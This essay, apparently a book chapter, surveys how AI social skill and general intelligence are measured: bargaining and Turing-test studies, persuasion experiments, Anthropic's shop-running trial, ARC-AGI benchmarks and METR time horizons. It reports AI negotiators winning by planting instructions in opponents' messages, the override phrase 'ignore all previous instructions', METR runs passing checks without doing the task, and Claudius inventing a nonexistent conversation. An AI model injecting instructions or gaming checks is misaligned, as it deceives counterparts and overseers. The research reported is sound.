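Repeated games can show whether a model that scores well also cooperates well. In a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play simple two-player games for several rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. GPT-4 scored well, but after its partner cheated once, it never cooperated again, even if the partner cooperated in every later round.

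GPT-4 did worse at a game in which the players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a partner who alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite. It could predict the partner's next move correctly when the researchers asked, but didn't use the prediction. When they told it to predict the move before choosing, it began to take turns. GPT-4 would have got full marks for understanding its partner if the researchers had tested only its predictions.

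Bargaining experiments have been larger. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which people around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The team then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these AIs. Warm negotiators tended to get better results, as theories of human negotiation predict, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. But some did well by using tricks aimed at machines, such as planting instructions in a message to the other side. A high rank in such a contest partly reflects the skill of the person who wrote the instructions, and it doesn't show how the system would do against an experienced human buyer.

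Anthropic ran a trial closer to ordinary life, Project Deal, which it described in April 2026. Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In some runs, Anthropic gave part of the group a weaker model. Those employees got worse deals but didn't notice, so customer satisfaction would be a poor marker of a system's bargaining skill.

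### Passing for human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine chats by text and tries to pass for a person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the version Turing described, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. This is harder for the machine than a one-to-one chat because the judge can compare the two directly. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers to take turns as judge and human witness in five-minute games, and analysed 1,023 games.

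The models got one of two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The *persona* set also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
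|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so it seemed more human than the humans, but that doesn't put it any closer to AGI than 50% would. Without the persona, it wasn't reliably better than ELIZA. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports Bergen's interpretation that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what appearing human requires. In this experiment, the researchers worked that out for the models, even though it is a large part of social skill.

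The typical five-minute game had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games, in which judges exchanged nearly three times as many. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. They count three systems in all as having passed.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's style or the flow of the conversation. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did this. This behaviour fits Bergen's conclusion that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness and not intelligence.

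A machine can also pass because its judges miss available evidence. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass or fail* with 3,824 human judges. People and GPT models answered questions about the Strange Stories, short tales about deception, irony and misunderstanding that psychologists use to test theory of mind. Judges then saw one human answer and one machine answer and had to pick out either the human one or the machine one.

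The researchers scored the judges on a scale where zero means guessing. When the judges looked for the human answer, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5, so GPT-5 nearly passed by this measure. But a simple statistical model could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation, repetition and typing mistakes, and GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge. The answers were still distinguishable, but the human judges were bad at spotting the difference. A machine's result on this test can therefore get worse when judges learn what to look for, even if the machine stays the same.

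None of these clues shows whether an answer about a character's motives was good. A machine could fail for using too many commas even if its answer was wise, and a spelling mistake could help it pass with a foolish one.

### Out-persuading debate champions

Changing someone's mind seems to demand more social understanding than chatting does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments. These included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and the researchers measured how far each listener's attitude moved on a 100-point scale.

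The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI still moved attitudes 6.0 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

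| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI slowed to human speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 | |

When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well across people and machines. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

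The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it says. But speed can't explain all of its ability, because the slowed AI still matched some of the world's best debaters after they had trained against it. It also may not have needed much insight into the person it was talking to. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts, which suggests that reading people well matters less in these conversations than one would expect.

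In the fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children any part of a real £1 bonus after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic.

The effects on attitudes had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the persuaders were strangers and used only text. A doctor or an old friend might do much better, and earning that kind of trust is a social achievement that a 14-minute chat can't measure.

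### An AI that runs a shop

Running a small shop requires all three kinds of adaptive skill at once. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

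Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, whose net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and at refusing improper ones. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

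Around the start of April, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its conceptual skills were mostly far above those of an ordinary shopkeeper, but it was much easier to take advantage of, so a Vineland interviewer would find it hard to place at a single level.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking customers and stock, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI acting as its manager helped less, because it shared many of the same weaknesses. Claudius also remained easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future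 price until someone mentioned that American law forbids trading onion futures.

The customers were employees who enjoyed trying to trick the model, so an ordinary shop might have been easier. Anthropic also had no human shopkeeper working under the same conditions, so we can't tell how far below an adult Claudius performed. Still, the trial revealed failures that only appear over weeks, including Claudius reversing a well-reasoned decision soon after making it. The second phase shows why a scale of support would be useful, since part of the improvement came from the model and part from the rules around it.

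### Social understanding or a narrower skill?

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it gets its answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. They found a group of attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when a story was about an out-of-date photograph instead of a person with an out-of-date belief, and even in tasks that used no natural language.

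This suggests that the model passes false-belief tasks partly by detecting mismatches, whether or not they involve anyone's mind. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that it also uses a process specific to beliefs. A sceptic can reasonably say that if the model handles a test much like a question about photographs, passing that test isn't good evidence that it understands people.

One reply is that people may also build their understanding of minds from more general abilities, and nobody discounts that understanding as a result. A general mechanism might be more dependable than a specialized one, because it could work in social situations that are new to the model. On this view only the results matter, and the DeepMind framework likewise evaluates systems by what they accomplish, not how they do it.

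The results are uneven in a way that favours the sceptic. GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves but didn't act on those predictions, GPT-4.5 passed for human only with a persona that researchers had written, and Claudius could explain why its discounts made no sense but kept giving them. A person who understood other people well enough to do what these models did would usually also manage what they failed to do. In these models, a high score on one is weak evidence of the other. These models are now old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps, but testing that requires tasks in which a system has to act.

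How much this matters depends on the decision. A government worried about mass persuasion can act on Hackenburg and colleagues' results without settling whether the AI understands its listeners, because their attitudes changed either way. An employer who wants an AI to handle complaints needs to know whether it will stay fair and hard to fool after weeks with the same customers. The employer would learn more from a month's trial alongside a new human employee, with a few customers secretly trying to cheat both, than from any of the conversation tests.

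## Markers of learning: unfamiliar games and puzzles

Ability profiles and persuasion experiments mostly measure what a system can already do. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can improve such results without making a system more intelligent. The ARC-AGI tests are instead meant to measure how efficiently a system learns.

### How developers buy skill

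One of Chollet's examples is Five, an OpenAI program for the video game Dota 2. Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. Five could also only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet describes two ways to make a program more skilled at a task without making it better at learning. Engineers can build in their own knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or they can add training data. In the extreme case, a program could store a good move for every kind of situation in a game, then look up the stored situation most like the current one. With enough entries it would play that game very well, but it would be useless at a different one.

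*Skill-acquisition efficiency* is how much ability a system gains on a new task for a given amount of experience. If two people start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one who plays better afterwards is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. An expert who has played for years may beat both, but winning is weak evidence of how well the expert learns.

### Chollet's formula

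In words, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and in symbols, slightly simplified, the intelligence of a system is

*I* = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

Here *θ* is the level of skill the task requires and *ω* is how much we value reaching it. The sum covers every course of training *C* that gets the system to that level and weights each one by its probability *p*(*C*), so a system that learns the task only half the time scores lower.

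The other three quantities are based on the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Prior knowledge, *P*, is the fraction of that program the system effectively has before it starts. Experience, *E*, is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the fraction still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. If the real task only repeats those examples, *GD* is zero.

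In this example, three systems reach the same skill on the same task, with *ω*, *θ* and the probability of success all set to 1. The other numbers are invented.

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Trained in advance | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The third system performs as well as the others but gets almost no credit, because it had nearly the whole solution before it began.

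Nobody can calculate this for a real system, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, so a practical test has to approximate it. Chollet's approach uses only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as the knowledge that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with basic ideas of number and shape. If every task is also new and comes with few examples, a high score should depend mostly on learning.

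Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything we mean by the word reduces to efficient learning, but acknowledges that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. The formula leaves out computing power, time and energy, which Chollet mentions as possible additions. A machine could therefore count as an efficient learner even if it used far more electricity than a person.

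### Two versions with coloured grids

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape, for example. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Each task has its own rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next. People take about 30 seconds on average.

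ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the private tasks by trying many combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), performance stayed below 20% until 2024, even though language models had grown enormously. That year, competitors reached 53.5% by letting models train further on the examples in each puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that pinpointed this change. The foundation is praising its own test, but the earlier flat scores did show that making models bigger wasn't enough.

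ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, and people needed about five minutes per task. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the second version stayed hard for AI systems for at most 16 months.

The makers suspect that models did well on both versions partly because they had practised. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. Few of the private puzzles are then surprising to the model, even though none has leaked. While ARC Prize was testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.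 This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score. In the formula, such practice would move the system from the first row of the table toward the last, and an ordinary accuracy score can't show that change.

In response, the makers replaced the grids with games and kept most of the games secret. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

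### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, revives the 2009 roadmap workshop's proposal to use unfamiliar video games as a test. The prompt describes the task as a game that the system should try to win, but doesn't give the rules or explain what counts as winning.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a meaningless name like tu93, because a descriptive one could give away the goal.

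A player might press each key to see what moves, discover that touching one kind of block ends the game, and guess from the layout that a marked square is the exit. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that this requires the ingredients of human intelligence "on a very small scale".

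The designers tried to rule out easy ways of winning. They accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

ARC Prize also tested each game on about ten members of the public, who had one attempt and no training, and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, which are the easier ones, and 145 of those attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the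 14 who tried another did.

Forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", because the makers chose rules that guarantee people a high score. This is a fair criticism of the 100% figure, which describes what a group of about ten people can do between them. Even so, OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, far above any leading model's score when the test came out.

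### Scoring one level

A player who tries everything will eventually learn some games, so the score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for a level that the AI finishes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. For example, if four people took 14, 18, 22 and 30 actions, the human figure is 22.

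| AI's actions | Calculation | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | (22 ÷ 11)² = 4 | 115%, the maximum |
| 22 | (22 ÷ 22)² = 1 | 100% |
| 40 | (22 ÷ 40)² = 0.30 | 30% |
| 110 | (22 ÷ 110)² = 0.04 | 4% |
| More than 110 | ARC Prize stops the run | 0% |

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose the AI matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes 40 actions on the fourth, for a level score of 0.30, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.30) ÷ 15, or 48%. Without finishing the fifth level, it couldn't have scored more than 67%. The overall result is the average of the game scores.

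Because of the squaring, a system that finishes every level of every game with twice as many actions as people scores 25%, which a reader could easily take to mean that it solved a quarter of the games. ARC Prize defends the squaring because it separates nearly human play from wasteful play. The caps also hide most of the difference between a system that is slightly better than people and one that is far better, which is another of momom2's complaints. Publishing the share of levels completed and the raw action counts would deal with both problems.

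Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score, so the test measures how much experience the system needs but not how much computation.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that finished only the tutorial level of a six-level game at human speed would get nearly 5% for that game, so the leading models were failing almost everywhere. A small program that relied mostly on organised trial and error had done better, winning a 2025 preview competition with 12.58%, although on different games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

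GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize tested it on private games with two harnesses and several settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that carries reasoning between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning carried over, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only people who finished the level, so beating it is harder than beating a typical member of the public. On the last level of the game that only two of 14 people completed, for example, the human figure comes from the slower of those two.

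Leading models tended either to fail or to play about as efficiently as people once they understood the rules. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win. Astra's notes suggest that it played efficiently by inventing a shorthand for positions, rules and plans, which let it work out a sequence of moves before making any.

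The 99.9% run was still expensive. It cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Joscha Bach's complaint to Musser about how much reading and computing power current systems need still applies, because the score doesn't account for either.

### One model with two scores

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move. The model can write notes to itself, but otherwise it must work the game out again each time.

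OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the harness that also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced roughly a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress. But ARC Prize then found a similarly important effect in its own tests of Astra on private games.

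Other harnesses help by adding knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that such gains reflect the designers' intelligence and don't carry over to new games. Carrying reasoning between requests adds no knowledge of the games, so it's much more likely to help with other long tasks.

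*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how far engineering can take a smaller model. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Using an open model on a single graphics card, they scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this to many complementary choices rather than any one component. The score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because Frieder built the system for this competition, while ARC Prize gave Astra no special preparation. The result does show that written notes can work well when the rest of the system uses them well.

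Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same interface. The higher score, 99.9%, is fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too, but it never required its human testers to play under those conditions. The higher score is also more relevant to customers if the product they are buying keeps its reasoning.

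Both figures measure the model together with its harness. Even the standard harness is software, and its developers decided what the model would remember. Anyone reporting a score should therefore name both the model and the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead leads with 99.9% and says that Astra "saturates" the test.

### Whether a test that falls in months was a good marker

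ARC-AGI-3 separated the best models from one another for less than six months. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 needed the special harness to reach 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 has been useful despite its short life. It detected a large change in what models could do, and its results disproved its makers' prediction about efficiency. It also still separates less capable models. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the games seem to require something that the grid puzzles don't.

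It was a poor guide to how far away success was, though, because a funder who saw 0.43% in May had little reason to expect 99.9% four months later. The rise looks like the sudden jump Goertzel predicted for tests with unannounced tasks, partly because the squared score and the harness's loss of earlier information made the earlier models look worse than they were. More detailed reporting would have given earlier warning of the rise.

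A more serious doubt is how much the high scores depend on practice before the test. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that solving the games "the right way" means without brute force and without training on millions of games. The score counts actions inside a game but can't count earlier practice. Keeping the private games secret and unlike the public ones makes practice less useful, but outsiders don't know what the leading models trained on. If those models had practised on enough similar games, part of the 99.9% would reflect that practice rather than learning during the test. The best check would be to test them on a new kind of game without announcing it beforehand.

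### What the games leave out

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even a perfect result on 135 games would demonstrate only a tiny part of that ability. The games have fixed rules, a small set of moves and a definite way to win. A player has to discover the goal but, unlike someone starting a business or research project, never has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

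The makers' warning that a high score doesn't prove AGI predates Astra. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) described the tests as measures of incremental progress. Under ARC Prize's definition, however, low scores can show that a system isn't an AGI. In April 2026 ARC Prize wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called its human results "the receipt". Those results no longer support that statement for the best models, so it now needs other evidence.

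The games do not test long-term memory. Players learn across the levels of a game, but most successful human attempts took under ten minutes, and a system does not have to remember anything once the game ends. Chollet's formula makes a similar simplification by assuming that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, although Chollet says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. People at work rely on skills they learned weeks or years ago, and GPT-5's ability profile shows a score of zero only for long-term memory storage.

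A test of lasting learning could use the same kind of games. Testers would let people and AI systems learn twenty of them, give both a month of unrelated work, and then present altered versions. A person or system that had kept the skills should need far fewer actions than a first-time player. The testers would have to decide in advance whether a system may consult notes it saved a month earlier and, if so, let people keep notes too.

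## Markers from work: task length, paid jobs and AI research

Several definitions of AGI, from Nilsson's employment test to OpenAI's charter, concern work, so researchers have looked for markers that resemble a job more closely than puzzles or games do. The best-known marker is the length of the tasks a system can finish.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR describes its current procedure for measuring time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

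METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a few seconds. Another task, making a tool for testing trading strategies run faster on graphics chips, takes about eight hours.

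METR then gives the AI the same tasks in a harness with suitable tools and runs it six times on each. Reviewers look for runs where the model passed the automatic check without doing the task.

Finally, METR plots the model's success against the logarithm of task length and fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In symbols, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

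*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*β* × log₂(*t* ÷ *h*)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. Every time the task doubles in length, the odds of failure grow by a factor of e^*β*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling raised the odds of failure by a factor of about 1.8.

Two published horizons are enough to work out the slope for one model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, the figure that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite for the most advanced model at the time. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

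*β* × log₂(720 ÷ 70) = ln 4

The 12-hour task is 3.36 doublings longer than the 70-minute one, so *β* is about 0.41. With this value, the formula gives the longest task for any other success rate.

| Required success rate | Longest task for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail only one time in a hundred on tasks that take a person 19 seconds. This estimate of its 99% horizon is very rough. With the average slope of 0.6, the same model's 99% horizon would be three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% success at any task length. Even so, an employer who needs dependable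 work should look at the 80% horizon first, and expect the tasks a model can do dependably to be much shorter still.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on its own. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few trial runs may therefore be more useful than the overall 50% to an employer with one recurring task.

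### From under an hour to 27 hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That fits the rest of the table fairly well, since going from 50 minutes to 27 hours took five doublings in about 20 months, or one every four months. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was one every seven months.

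The measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR thought the new tasks probably followed a slightly different pattern of difficulty.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones could no longer set an upper limit on the best models' time horizons. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, its time horizon becomes very uncertain, because the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR warns on its page that anything above 16 hours is unreliable on that set of tasks.

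Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could spare a month. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The 27-hour figure is based on a better range of tasks than the 12-hour figure was, but the longer a task is, the harder it is to know how long it takes people.

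### Tasks that need judgment

A computer can check the answers to METR's original tasks. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, so METR's time horizon measures models on the kind of work their training suits best. Choosing a research question is harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

METR therefore added tests that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising AI benchmarks, welcomed these tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

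Models do much better at coding. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and that models are improving on work that is hard to score. But "no useful designs" is an all-or-nothing result, which can hide improvement. It would help if METR's staff ranked each design against human ones without knowing who wrote it.

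Both tests closely resemble an AI researcher's daily work, so they provide direct evidence about whether models could take over AI research. They provide weaker evidence about judgment in law or nursing, where people learn to recognize good work in other ways.

### Tidy tasks and slow humans

Long before METR added the judgment tests, critics complained that its tasks were too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a single mistake rarely carries a penalty, no other people or agents are involved, and the setting doesn't change unless the AI changes it. METR also rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought writing a good research paper would score between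 9 and 15. On the messier half of the tasks, none of the models in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

METR replies that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. It also found exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels. Those findings support the trend but not the specific number of hours. METR's *Notes* reports a large gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work. Software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of a well-known coding benchmark.

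Witkin criticizes the human completion times more harshly. METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 of its main tasks, or about three per task, and recruited mostly through its staff's professional network. It paid people by the hour, with bonuses for speed that only some could win, so slower work could pay better. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR compared these hired testers with its own engineers on problems from METR's software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If that ratio held elsewhere, someone who knew the project could do a "12-hour" task in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours.

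METR accepts part of this. It describes the horizon as the time a new employee or freelancer would need, not someone who already knows the project. It also argues that the trend would hold even if the times were wrong by a factor of ten. That is right if the factor is the same for tasks of every length, because the error would then shift the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin doubts that it is the same, because expertise may reduce the time by a much larger factor on long tasks than on short ones. Real growth would then be slower than it appears on the graph.

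ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because people who give up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. This counts against Witkin's claim that the human times are too long. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

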